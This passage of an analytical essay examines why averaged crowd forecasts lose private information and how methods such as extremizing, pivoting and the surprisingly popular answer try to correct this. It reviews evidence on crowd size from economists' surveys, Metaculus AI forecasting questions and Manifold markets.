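$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{4 \times 10} = 0.275.$$

Adding more specialists like these would bring the error closer to 0.25, but never below it. The earlier formula gives this floor when ρ = 0.5.

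Together, the specialists hold eleven independent signals. Someone who saw all eleven would average them and have an error of 1/11, or about 0.09. The average forecast has three times that error because it gives the public signal half of the weight instead of one eleventh. Each specialist is right to give it half, because they have only two signals, but that weight is much too high for a group with eleven.

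Now add generalists who know only the public signal and therefore forecast $s$, with a squared error of 1 each.

| Crowd | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|
| 10 specialists | 0.275 |
| 10 specialists and 1 generalist | 0.318 |
| 10 specialists and 10 generalists | 0.569 |
| 10 specialists and 90 generalists | 0.903 |
| 10 specialists and 990 generalists | 0.990 |

With only seven generalists, the mean is already worse than a single specialist. The median does even worse. With eleven generalists, the median is always exactly $s$, even if all ten specialists are on the same side of it. In a crowd with 90 generalists, the median therefore has an error of 1, and the specialists' forecasts don't affect it.

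Everyone in this crowd gives the best forecast their information allows. As in the earlier example of specialists and outsiders, drawing random groups would hide the loss, because the error of the mean forecast would fall from 0.95 for one person to 0.90 for the whole crowd.

In the model, public information can also help every forecaster but harm the crowd. If the ten specialists ignored the public signal and reported only their private ones, each would have an error of 1 instead of 0.5, but their average would have an error of 0.1 instead of 0.275. Something similar seems to happen with real people. *Operational Collective Intelligence of Humans and Machines* (Gurney, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of company earnings estimates in which people with access to public information gave too little weight to their private information. Their individual estimates became more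 accurate, but the crowd's became less accurate.

The generalists make the crowd less accurate because they have no information beyond the public signal. If each of the 90 instead worked from a separate source, the mean of all hundred forecasts would have an error of about 0.04, even if each source had an error variance of 4. Each generalist would be far less accurate than those in the table, but their errors would cancel. A little independent evidence on top of the public signal helps much less. If each generalist had both the public signal and a weak private signal with an error variance of 9, they would rightly give the private signal a tenth of the weight, and the crowd's error would still be 0.74.

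The model also assumes that the specialists have good judgment. If enthusiasm for their field pushes all ten forecasts one unit too high, the error of their average rises from 0.275 to 1.275, and adding the 90 generalists then lowers it to 0.91. If all ten rely on the same unpublished result, their average has an error of 0.5, the same as one specialist's forecast.

### Why an average wastes private information

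Changing the type of average doesn't solve the problem. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) considers every method whose answer lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, including the median, the weighted mean and the trimmed mean (the mean without the most extreme forecasts). In one example, one doctor sees a patient's scan, another sees the same patient's blood test, and each concludes there is a 90% chance the patient is healthy. Someone who had seen both results would be more than 90% sure, but any average of the two forecasts is still 90%.

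If forecasters use their information accurately, those who know more give forecasts that vary more from one question to the next. A weather forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30% of days says 30% every day, while one who knew everything would say 0 or 100%. A forecast that used everything the group knew would therefore vary at least as much as the forecasts of its best-informed member. But a mean with fixed weights always varies less than the most variable forecaster in it, so it must leave out some of what the group knew. Satopää proves a similar result for any average that falls strictly between the forecasts whenever they differ, as long as the forecasters have a finite amount of information.

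The loss is easiest to see when one person knows the decisive fact. In Satopää's example, forecasters estimate the chance that a die roll is even. One forecaster learns only whether the die shows a 1, and another learns only whether it shows a 6. If it shows a 1, the first forecaster says 0%. The other, who can rule out only the 6, says 40%. Their average is 20%, but the right answer is 0%.

An average of forecasts gives too little weight to information that only one forecaster has. Researchers often say instead that it counts shared information too many times, but Satopää thinks this isn't quite right. Suppose two analysts are forecasting how much a company's sales will grow. Both know about a new product that will add $6 million. Only one knows about a new shop that will add $3 million, and only the other knows about an export order worth $9 million. Their forecasts are $9 million and $15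 million, which average $12 million, although together they know about $18 million. The average includes all of the shared $6 million but only half of each private amount. Adding the two forecasts gives $24 million, which counts the shared amount twice.

Someone who sees only the 9 and the 15 can't tell which part is shared, so even the best rule is a compromise. If the three pieces of information typically matter equally, the best rule is to take two thirds of the sum, here $16 million. This counts the shared information a little too much in order to lose less of the private information. In the model with ten specialists, the signals are separate measurements of the same quantity instead of parts of a total, so giving the private signals too little weight means giving the public one too much. In both cases, the average gives too much weight to what everybody knows relative to private information.

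Averages work well when people have nearly the same information and differ only in their mistakes. At Galton's fair, 787 people looked at the same ox, and their mean guess of 1,197 pounds was one pound off. Most real forecasts differ because people have different information and also make different mistakes. Satopää warns that a method that treats every difference as information will also pick up the mistakes, so anyone who corrects an average has to judge which of the two matters more.

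### Pushing the average away from 50%

The simplest correction is to make the average more extreme, which forecasters call extremizing. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) explains it with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Two experts each see a different toss. An expert who sees heads should put the coin's chance of heads at 2/3. If both see heads, their average is also 2/3, but the right answer given both tosses is 3/4. The average is too close to 50% because each expert's estimate uses only part of the evidence.

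A common formula for extremizing an average probability $p$ is

$$p' = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a},$$

where a value of $a$ above 1 moves the forecast towards 0 or 100%. In the coin example, $a$ would need to be about 1.6. If the two doctors had started at 50% and their tests were completely independent, the right value would be 2, and the combined forecast would be 98.8%.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, show that the right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. The essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) illustrates this with a president whose ten advisers all say 70%. If the advisers are clones with the same information, the president's estimate should be 70%. If one has satellite images, another has broken a code and a third has spoken to informants, the estimate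 should be much higher.

Extremizing, which means pushing the average forecast away from 50%, worked well on the Good Judgment Project's questions about world events. Satopää reports that it significantly improved the simple average's Brier score. According to the timelines essay, the project's co-leader Philip Tetlock found that large adjustments helped, so a diverse group's 30% might become 15% or even 10%.

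The same adjustment makes forecasts worse if the forecasters have mostly the same information. Suppose a hundred people read the same reports and correctly conclude that an event has a 70% chance. Using $a = 2$ raises this to 84% and worsens the expected Brier score from 0.210 to 0.231. Forecasts on technical AI questions may often be like this, because few forecasters have any private evidence. An organiser can choose $a$ based on what would have worked on past questions, but a value that works for elections may not work for AI benchmarks.

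Extremizing a forecast away from 50% can move it in the wrong direction. Forecasters' separate evidence is the reason to adjust their average, so the average should move away from the probability they would give without that evidence, which need not be 50%. Suppose an AI breakthrough has a 10% chance based on public information, and two specialists with independent private evidence each raise this to 30%. Their combined evidence justifies about 62%, but extremizing their 30% average away from 50% would lower it to 16%.

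### Asking people what others will say

Because the forecasts alone don't show who knows what, some researchers ask a second question. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, ask people for their own forecast and for their guess at the average of everyone else's. Someone with only public information gives the same number twice. A specialist whose private evidence points upwards gives a high forecast but expects others to be lower, because they haven't seen that evidence. So if the average forecast $\bar f$ is higher than the average guess about others $\bar g$, the private information probably points upwards, and the method, called pivoting, moves the crowd's forecast further that way:

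$$\text{pivoted forecast} = \bar f + \psi(\bar f - \bar g).$$

Palley and Soll's cautious version, the minimal pivot, uses $\psi = 1$. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, argues for $\psi = 2$, the largest value that never makes a big crowd's expected error worse than the simple mean's, whatever the share of specialists and however good their evidence. The ideal value in a large crowd is $1/(pw)$, where $p$ is the share of people with private information and $w$ is the weight they give it. In the model above, with 90 generalists, this is 1/(0.1 × 0.5) = 20. Here are the squared errors in that model if everyone answers both questions ideally:

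| Method | 10 specialists | 10 specialists and 90 generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.275 | 0.903 |
| Pivot with ψ = 1 | 0.119 | 0.815 |
| Pivot with ψ = 2 | 0.100 | 0.733 |
| Pivot with ideal ψ | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| All signals pooled | 0.091 | 0.091 |

Pivoting works very well for the specialists alone but helps the mixed crowd only a little. The ideal pivot would work for the mixed crowd too, but it multiplies both a tiny difference and any noise in people's guesses by 20. It also requires knowing how many specialists there are, and an organiser who could identify them could ask only them.

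Rilling compared the methods on data from twelve experiments, and both pivots had lower errors than the mean in all twelve. In one experiment, which closely resembles the model, everyone saw some tosses of a biased coin, some people saw extra tosses of their own, and everyone estimated the chance of heads. As in the model, the median did worst, with a typical error of 14.5 points, compared with 12.8 for the mean, 10.7 for the minimal pivot and 9.4 for the pivot with $\psi = 2$.

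The gains were much smaller for real forecasts. On 96 first-round games in the US college basketball tournament, both pivots lowered the typical error from 0.434 to 0.431. Part of the error on a yes/no question is luck, which no method can remove, and fans probably also have little private information about basketball. In Palley and Soll's experiment with 72 coins, people's answers to both questions drifted towards 50%, and the minimal pivot helped most when the coin was nearly fair. Extremizing helps most when the true chance is near 0 or 100%, so the two methods aren't interchangeable.

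Prelec and colleagues use a similar second question to choose between answers. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Asking people how confident they were didn't help, because both sides were about equally sure. But people who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. So people predicted more yes votes than there were, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer. Their rule is to pick the answer that gets more votes than people predict.

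Prelec and colleagues suppose that 60% of people would say Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania if it weren't, and 90% would if it were. People who know these figures but not whether Philadelphia is the capital predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. The actual vote is 60%, which is lower than predicted, so Philadelphia isn't the capital. Prelec and colleagues also prove that no method based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer, because two questions with opposite answers can produce exactly the same votes and confidence.

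Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that the vote would split about evenly, so their predictions gave the rule little information.

All of these questions had answers that somebody could already know. Prelec and colleagues accept that the rule can find only the answer that best fits the evidence people have, which may be incomplete or misleading. It can also mistake a wrong minority for an informed one. Suppose 20% of a crowd believe a false rumour that a laboratory has a breakthrough, and expect half of the others to believe it too. The other 80% have hardly heard it and think 95% of people agree with them. On average, the crowd then predicts that 14% believe the rumour. The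 actual figure is 20%, so the rumour is the surprisingly popular answer.

Both methods need a question that forecasting platforms and surveys rarely ask, and respondents who haven't just seen the crowd's forecast. Weighting people by their track record can also favour the better informed, but only if they have past forecasts to score.

### When forecasters see each other's answers

People can also share what they know before they make their final forecasts. The best-known warning against this is *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), which reports on twelve sessions at ETH Zurich with twelve students in each. The students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006, and gave five estimates in a row for each. After each round, they saw the group's average for two of the questions,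 all twelve estimates for another two, and nobody else's answers for the rest. They earned money for accurate estimates and could not talk to each other.

When the students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved much closer together, but the group's error didn't change significantly. The true answer also tended to be nearer the edge of the range of estimates, and the students became more confident.

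The groups shared an error from the start. The median first estimate was too low on all six questions, by 57 to 61% on three of them. Seeing more estimates that were too low could hardly have corrected this.

The paper's title overstates its results. Lorenz and colleagues note that the group's error fell slightly when students saw the average. The average member's squared error equals the group's squared error plus the spread, so if the spread shrinks while the group's error stays the same, individual answers have improved on average. The harm comes when someone sees the final estimates and takes their agreement as a sign of accuracy. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes making use of the same behaviour by giving more weight to people who hardly change their answers after seeing everyone else's.

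Later experiments found that seeing other people's answers can help. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control condition. They found that influence reliably improved the group's estimates in the decentralised networks. The centralised networks made estimates worse, according to *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, Northwestern University's short summary of the research.

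The model with ten specialists and 90 generalists suggests why results differ. If every generalist moves halfway towards the specialists' average, the error of the crowd's mean falls from 0.90 to 0.53. If every specialist moves halfway towards the crowd's average, the error rises to 0.95. The result depends on whether the people who know less move more. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They concluded that the network's shape isn't enough to predict the effect of social influence, which also depends on how the first estimates are distributed.

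Results for professionals are also mixed. Adjodah, Leng and colleagues (2020), in *Social Learning and the Accuracy-Risk Trade-off in the Wisdom of the Crowd*, had 2,037 finance professionals predict the prices of shares, oil and gold over seven three-week rounds. Participants made a prediction, saw a chart of other people's predictions and recent prices, and then revised their own. Predictions that relied more on other people's were less accurate on average, but their accuracy varied less from round to round. These predictions were more accurate in the round that ended with the Brexit vote, but that result comes from a single round. The researchers also had to use a model to estimate how much each person had relied on others.

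Discussion may work better than seeing numbers because people can explain their reasons. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) reports that combining the conclusions of several small groups that had debated face to face gave better answers than the usual crowd method. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) adds that people's individual answers also become more accurate after such debates. Suppose the model's hundred people sit at ten tables with one specialist at each. The average of the ten tables' forecasts has an error of 0.275 if every specialist persuades their table, the same as the specialists on their own, and an error of 1 if every table outvotes its specialist.

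The debates that worked were about general knowledge, where it is easy to judge whether an answer is right, according to the 2017 study. Someone who hears that Pennsylvania's capital is Harrisburg may well recognise the answer as correct. A forecast about AI is harder to judge because nobody in the debate can check it until the outcome is known, and the most persuasive person may not be the best informed. An employee who knows a laboratory's plans may not be free to mention them.

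## What survey and platform records show as crowds grow

Shared information and copying limit how much a crowd gains from adding forecasters, but theory alone can't establish how strict that limit is for real crowds. Researchers have looked for the limit in three main sets of records: a long-running survey of economists, yes/no questions on all topics on Metaculus, and Metaculus questions about AI. The survey gives the clearest numbers. The main Metaculus studies date from 2023 or earlier, so they describe the crowds and AI questions of that time.

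### Economists forecasting growth and inflation

The US Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected economists' quarterly forecasts since the end of 1968. The number of participants fell until the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took over in 1990, and has been around 40 since then. The average participant stayed for 15 quarters, and the longest stay was 125 quarters.

Diebold and colleagues used the survey's forecasts of economic growth and inflation up to mid-2023, made one to four quarters ahead. For each group size from 1 to 20, they picked a random group in every quarter, averaged its members' errors, squared the result and averaged the squares over all quarters. They repeated this 30,000 times for each size. They then found the correlation between forecasters' errors, ρ, that best fitted the fall in mean squared error as groups grew.

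| | Growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| ρ, one quarter ahead | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| ρ, two to four quarters ahead | 0.83–0.84 | 0.63–0.65 |
| Squared error of 5 forecasters, as a share of one forecaster's | 84% | 66% |
| Squared error of 15 forecasters, as a share of one forecaster's | 82% | 61% |
| Typical miss of 1 forecaster | 4.3 points | 1.9 points |
| Typical miss of 5 forecasters | 4.0 points | 1.6 points |
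| Typical miss of 15 forecasters | 3.9 points | 1.5 points |

The errors in the table are for forecasts one quarter ahead. Those for groups of 5 and 15 come from the fitted formula, which matches the errors of the random groups almost exactly. Going from five economists to fifteen lowers the typical error by less than a tenth of a percentage point for both growth and inflation. Using all forty would reduce the squared error to about 81% of one forecaster's for growth and 59% for inflation.

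Averaging helps more with inflation than with growth because economists disagree more about how to forecast inflation. Diebold and colleagues point out that simple rules based on recent growth are hard to beat, so most growth forecasts are similar, while economists use many competing models of inflation. Individual inflation forecasts are also more often terrible, and averaging a larger group reduces the risk of relying on one of them.

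The correlation of 0.80 for growth can arise without economists copying each other. Part of it comes from events nobody could have foreseen, such as a sudden recession, which make everyone wrong in the same direction. Another part probably comes from the figures Diebold and colleagues used to score the forecasts. Statistical agencies revise their growth figures for years, and the study compares every forecast with the figures as they stood in December 2023. An economist in 1975 who exactly predicted the first published number would still have an error equal to the later revisions, and those revisions would also be part of everyone else's error.

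The inflation estimates are also fairly uncertain, with standard errors of 0.07 to 0.08, so the small rise in ρ at longer horizons may be chance. Each estimate is an average over 55 years, so it cannot show whether the correlation is higher in recessions than in booms, as Diebold and colleagues suggest it may be.

They conclude that the survey may need fewer participants, although much would depend on which ones stayed. Nearly everyone in the survey is a professional, so the data can't show what would happen if less knowledgeable people joined, which is the case that matters most for questions that need specialist knowledge.

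Averaging mathematically guarantees that the economists' curve falls, but Metaculus uses a median and scores probabilities, so its curve might not. For the economists, the choice between mean and median matters little. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) examined more than ten thousand sets of forecasts from the same survey, and the median was closer to the truth than the mean in 50.4% of them. The median beat every participant in 2.6% of the sets, and the mean did so in 1.5%.

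### Larger and smaller crowds on Metaculus

*How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, published by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examines how far to trust a Metaculus forecast that only a few people have made. Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the organisation, analysed 626 yes/no questions with time horizons of less than a year. He scored the Community Prediction a quarter of the way through each question's life. A later score would have reflected more of the news that settles a question and also attracts new forecasters.

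A straight line through the results gave an improvement of 0.012 in the Brier score for each doubling of the crowd (lower is better). At that rate, going from 8 forecasters to 128 would lower the score by 0.048, or about a quarter. The 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement of 0.026 per doubling to a worsening of 0.002, so the data don't quite rule out no effect at all. Dillon also sorted the questions by crowd size, first with all of them and then without those on which the crowd was already below 10% or above 90%:

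| Forecasters | Questions | Brier score | Brier score without near-certain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–7 | 11 | 0.196 | 0.216 |
| 8–11 | 14 | 0.196 | 0.238 |
| 12–15 | 19 | 0.180 | 0.189 |
| 16–22 | 64 | 0.198 | 0.204 |
| 23–31 | 109 | 0.174 | 0.184 |
| 32–45 | 173 | 0.170 | 0.178 |
| 46–63 | 177 | 0.168 | 0.174 |
| 64–90 | 144 | 0.172 | 0.226 |
| 91–127 | 83 | 0.133 | 0.148 |
| 128–181 | 31 | 0.150 | 0.152 |

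When all the questions are included, the score hardly changes between 23 and 90 forecasters and then drops sharply. Without the near-certain questions, crowds of 64 to 90 do worse than crowds of 12 to 15. Some of these jumps must be noise, since the smallest groups contain only 10 to 20 questions. The question counts in the table add up to 825 instead of 626, and Dillon doesn't explain the difference.

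Dillon concluded that he would trust a forecast from ten people about as much as one from thirty. The straight line gives ten people a slightly worse score than thirty, 0.193 compared with 0.174, a gap of about 10%. His conclusion is reasonable, but it reflects noise in the data as well as the small gain.

Comparing different questions can mislead, because easy questions may attract more people. A reader of Dillon's article checked this by drawing random groups from the forecasts standing just before questions closed. Popular questions had better scores at every group size, and nearly all of that advantage disappeared once the reader removed questions with forecasts below 5% or above 95%. Scores still improved with group size up to around 100 people. The few people who forecast on an obscure question may also be the site's most committed users, which would make small crowds look better than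 they usually are.

The overall link between crowd size and accuracy is weak. A commenter on *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best* found a correlation of −0.08 between the number of forecasters on a Metaculus question and its Brier score, which accounts for less than 1% of the variance in scores between questions.

Dillon tried to avoid the problem by following the same questions as their crowds grew. On 163 questions that ended up with 32 to 90 forecasts, the average Brier score was 0.236 with two forecasts, 0.232 with four, 0.197 with eight, 0.193 with sixteen and 0.179 with thirty-two. On 30 questions with more than 90 forecasters, the average was 0.198 with eight, 0.178 with sixteen, 0.193 with thirty-two and 0.173 with ninety.

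This removes differences between questions but brings in time, since the 32nd person forecasts later than the 2nd and may know more. That seems to matter for the 163 questions. If averaging were the only cause, most of the gain should come from the first few forecasters. Fitted to the scores for 2 and 32 forecasters, the formula for correlated errors gives about 0.205 for 4 forecasters, but they scored 0.232. The gain came later than averaging alone would produce, as we'd expect if some of it came from news.

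### Did later forecasters copy earlier ones?

Copying was a worry because the scoring system rewarded it. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that, under a relative Brier score, someone who knows nothing about a question scores better by entering the crowd's average than by not forecasting. One of its authors, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, thought that a new user who entered the community median on every question could reach the top 100 within a few months. People who forecast this way also tend not to update, so their copied forecasts still count toward the crowd's forecast after they are out of date. According to the paper, copying is less of a concern when new users then adjust the forecast a little, since these small adjustments may be enough to improve the crowd's forecast.

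Dillon reasoned that if later forecasters mostly copied the median, the forecasts would bunch together as the crowd grew. He measured the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the forecasts. It was 19 percentage points with two forecasters, 22 with four, and about 21 with eight, sixteen and thirty-two. The crowd's forecast shifted by an average of 12 points as the crowd grew from two people to four, and by 7 points as it grew from sixteen to thirty-two.

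This test could have detected a large increase in copying. If none of the first four forecasters had copied but a fifth of the first thirty-two had, the spread of a bell-shaped set of forecasts would have shrunk from 22 points to about 16. The test can't detect copying at a constant rate, as Dillon acknowledges. Another reader examined individual forecasts and found that people pick the exact median unusually often, even after accounting for their preference for multiples of five.

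So the crowd was probably not just repeating its first few members, though its forecasts still weren't independent.

### Random groups from the same crowd

Dillon had only the crowd's combined forecasts, but *More Is Probably More* (Nikos Bosse, posting as nikos, 2023) used individual ones. Bosse selected yes/no questions that attracted at least 150 forecasters in the first quarter of their lifetime, provided that quarter lasted no more than a year. For each group size, he drew 5,000 random groups from a question's forecasters, calculated what the Community Prediction would have been from each group alone, and averaged the scores. He compared group sizes within each question, so larger crowds can't look better just because popular questions are easier.

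The average score kept improving as the groups grew, even beyond 100 people, but the gains shrank. The spread of scores between random groups of the same size fell steeply at first and changed little once groups reached about 30 people. Bosse gives no precise figures for the gains because they varied a lot depending on which questions were chosen.

Dillon's figures give a rough idea of how far a random group's mean should fall from the whole crowd's mean. An interquartile range of 21 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 16 points if the forecasts follow a bell curve. The typical gap would then be 7 points for five forecasters, 5 for ten, 3 for thirty and 1.6 for a hundred, so the mean of a group smaller than about thirty depends a good deal on who is in it.

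The effect on accuracy is much smaller than these distances suggest. When random groups average their forecasts, their expected Brier score exceeds the whole crowd's by the variance of the forecasts divided by the group size. With a standard deviation of 16 points, the variance is about 0.024, so a group of 8 would score 0.003 worse than the whole crowd and a group of 128 only 0.0002 worse. Dillon's straight line gives a difference of 0.048 between crowds of those sizes, about seventeen times as much. Stray forecasts could increase the variance, but hardly by enough to account for a difference that large.

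Most of the difference that Dillon measured must therefore come from something other than averaging out individual disagreement. The questions with larger crowds may have been easier, or their forecasts may have come later. Larger crowds may also know more, because someone among a hundred people finds a useful source and posts it in the comments, which improves everybody's forecast.

In Bosse's data, going from 100 forecasters to 200 improved the Brier score by nearly the same percentage as going from 10 to 20, which simple averaging doesn't explain. With randomly chosen groups, the absolute gain from 100 to 200 should be only a tenth of the gain from 10 to 20. A reader pointed out that some of his curves did flatten faster. Part of the explanation may be that he measured percentage changes. On a question where the crowd is almost exactly right, each doubling of the group can halve a tiny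 error, which counts as a 50% improvement but has no practical use.

Time is probably the more important explanation. A small random group may consist entirely of people who forecast weeks ago, while a large one almost always includes someone recent, and Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. Suppose 200 people forecast an event that later happens. The first 100 say 40%, and the other 100 say 70% after important news comes out. If the platform simply used the newest forecast in the group, the average Brier score would be 0.225 for one random person, 0.098 for a group of five and 0.090 for a group of twenty. Larger groups score better here only because they are more likely to include someone who forecast after the news, though the curve seems to show the benefit of more opinions. People forecasting at the same time all had the same information. The effect is weaker in the real Community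 Prediction, which doesn't depend only on the newest forecast.

On one of Bosse's questions, larger groups did worse because the forecasts made around 10 March were less accurate than those made on 25 February. He tried to separate the effect of time from that of crowd size but couldn't do it convincingly. He guesses that his method somewhat overstates the gain from extra forecasters.

One way to control for timing is to compare only forecasts made close together. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* does this for individuals by scoring each forecast against the median of the 11 forecasts other people made just before it. Comparing groups of different sizes within such a window would remove most of the timing problem.

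Another bias works in the opposite direction. Five people drawn at random from a crowd of 200 may have seen the crowd's forecast and read its comments before making their own forecasts. They may therefore look better than five people working alone, because drawing the group afterwards doesn't remove the influence of the other 195.

It also cannot show what new kinds of people would add. Bosse notes that someone who advertises a question on Twitter will attract forecasters unlike those already there, and that large numbers of beginners can join questions on popular political topics. When he compared only questions with more than 100 forecasters, a quarter of the way through their lives, larger crowds no longer had better scores and may have done slightly worse.

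A tournament with recruited forecasters gives a useful comparison. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, report on 1,085 people who forecast 398 questions over eight months, mostly about politics, economics and health. The researchers tested what would have happened with fewer forecasts. Their Brier score runs from 0 to 2:

| Forecasts used | Share of all forecasts | Brier score |
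|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.397 |
| A random selection | 62% | 0.402 |
| Without the forecasters who had done worst so far | 61% | 0.376 |
| The same, with a limit on crowded questions | 38% | 0.375 |

Removing more than a third of the forecasts at random raised the error by about 1%, while removing a similar number from the weakest forecasters lowered it by 5%. The method identified weak forecasters using only questions that had already closed, so it didn't rely on hindsight. Crowds were probably still large after the cuts, because the 547 people on the experimental platform made about 184 forecasts per question, counting updates.

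Benjamin and colleagues also added forecasts from statistical models. Their best method gave a model the same weight as eight average people on questions with a long series of past data, and four on other questions. Across questions, the models' scores had a correlation of only 0.3 with those of the best combined human forecast, so the two often did badly on different questions. Adding the models to the average improved the Brier score by 2 or 3%, which was not statistically significant on its own, but the improvement was more noticeable when the researchers removed many of the human forecasts. This fits the theory that adding one forecaster who makes different mistakes helps an average as much as adding several who make the same ones.

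### Metaculus on AI

In 2023, an outside analysis concluded that Metaculus's crowd performed close to chance on yes/no questions about AI. Metaculus replied with a review of all its resolved AI questions. On 64 yes/no questions, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.207, against 0.25 for always saying 50%. The outside analysis's score of 0.237 came from a smaller set of questions.

The sample of 64 questions is small enough that luck matters. Metaculus simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd, one whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, on the same questions, and it scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Metaculus suspects that AI questions are harder than most, but the score alone isn't enough to establish that.

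Metaculus did better on 88 numerical questions, which it scored with a measure that works like the Brier score averaged over every possible threshold, such as whether the result will be above 40, above 41 and so on. The Community Prediction scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range. A second forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the combined forecast towards the extremes. It beat the Community Prediction on yes/no questions (0.182 against 0.207) but was slightly worse on numerical ones (0.103 against 0.096). Metaculus was evaluating its own forecasts, though it describes its method in detail.

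*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined more directly whether crowd size mattered on AI questions. The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned the tournament in 2019, with prize money and 111 questions on four subjects: AI benchmark scores, computing power, numbers of research papers, and economic measures such as the value of technology companies. Some questions had horizons of six months and others more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved clearly.

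Prieto used the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when each question closed. Questions had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and neither the number of forecasters nor the number of forecasts correlated with accuracy. Accuracy was also no worse on questions with longer horizons, although the distant future is usually harder to forecast.

This result is what we would expect mathematically. If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from 25 forecasters to 100 lowers the squared error by only 3%. With 69 questions, a correlation with crowd size would have to be about 0.24 to be statistically significant, so a 3% gain would be too small to detect. Prieto thinks crowds of 25 or more are probably past the point where size makes a difference. The data are consistent with that view, but they include no small crowds for comparison.

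Prieto measured accuracy with a version of the log score in which higher is better and zero means no better than spreading the probability evenly over the question's range. The tournament's forecasts averaged 0.70, and about 70% of them scored above zero. The average for all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17.

This score depends on the range that the question's author chose, so the gap between 0.70 and 2.17 is not a reliable measure of how badly the crowd understood AI. Suppose someone spreads a forecast evenly between 40 and 60, and the answer is 50. If the question allowed answers from 0 to 100, the forecast is five times as concentrated as an even spread over that range and scores 1.61 (the natural logarithm of 5). If it allowed only 30 to 70, the same forecast scores 0.69. AI questions may well have been harder, as Prieto suggests, or may have attracted fewer or less careful forecasters,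 but they may also have had tighter ranges.

The tournament's crowd expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much on computing power and numbers of papers, and its economic forecasts were slightly too high. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts taken together were neither too high nor too low. But anyone who needed a forecast of next year's benchmark scores would still have got one that was too low, and another hundred forecasters with the same expectations wouldn't have corrected it.

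Prieto questions how much some of these measures reveal about AI. The computing questions included the TOP500, a list of the fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Six-month paper counts may depend on conference deadlines. The crowd was also overconfident on questions where it was too optimistic. On those questions, the result was more likely to fall below the crowd's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th, although a well-calibrated forecast would put four times as many results in the second range.

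Prieto's article also describes an earlier series of Metaculus questions about AI, from late 2019 and early 2020, on a separate part of the site. The forecasters were a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts, and they showed no sign of bias. On numerical questions they averaged 1.77, against 0.70 in the later tournament. The two groups answered different questions, and the 1.77 comes from only 11, so the gap isn't strong evidence for a smaller, better-informed crowd. It could reflect better forecasters, easier questions or wider ranges.

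To isolate the effect of crowd size, an experiment would have to assign forecasters at random to crowds of 5, 20 and 100, give every crowd the same questions at the same time, and stop forecasters from seeing each other's forecasts. To test the effect of specialist knowledge as well, some crowds would need more specialists than others. The AI tournaments are far from this design, and on Metaculus people choose their own questions, arrive at different times and can see what others think.

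### Newer records

The economists' survey study is from 2026, but research on the platforms has moved on from crowd size. Metaculus's later work is largely about automated forecasters. *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* collects the site's studies from October 2024 to May 2026, which compare AI systems with each other and with top human forecasters.

The closest recent equivalent for people concerns Manifold, a prediction market where users bet play money called mana. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* compares the accuracy of markets with the amount bet on them. Accuracy improved up to about 10,000 mana, with most of the gain in the first 1,000, and then stopped improving or got worse. Prieto mentions a similar claim from Manifold itself, that adding traders beyond about 15 makes little difference to calibration.

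Betting volume does not measure the number of people betting, since one rich trader can supply much of it. A reader also spotted a more serious flaw in the analysis. It left out markets with few traders or short lives, but nobody knows at the time of a forecast how many traders a market will end up with or when it will resolve. The author accepted the criticism and decided to withdraw the post and redo the work.

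The figures for different subjects are still a rough guide. They show how much of the error a market removes compared with always forecasting the rate at which such markets resolve Yes. Three days after opening, markets about US politics removed 25% of the error, those about AI 17%, and those about mathematics 5%. Three days before they resolved, the figures were 67%, 64% and 39%. The data included 4,215 AI markets and 400 mathematics markets. The early gap fits the idea that an ordinary crowd contributes less on specialist questions, but the selection flaw affects these numbers too.

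More traders seem to protect a market from bad bets. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites research in which randomly placed trades moved Manifold's prices for weeks, and moved them further in markets with fewer traders and less betting. This is some of the better evidence that size helps because the trades were random, although the number of traders was not randomized. The paper's explanation is that a mistaken price lasts when few informed people are willing to bet against it. If so, a bigger crowd helps mainly by making it more likely to include such a person.

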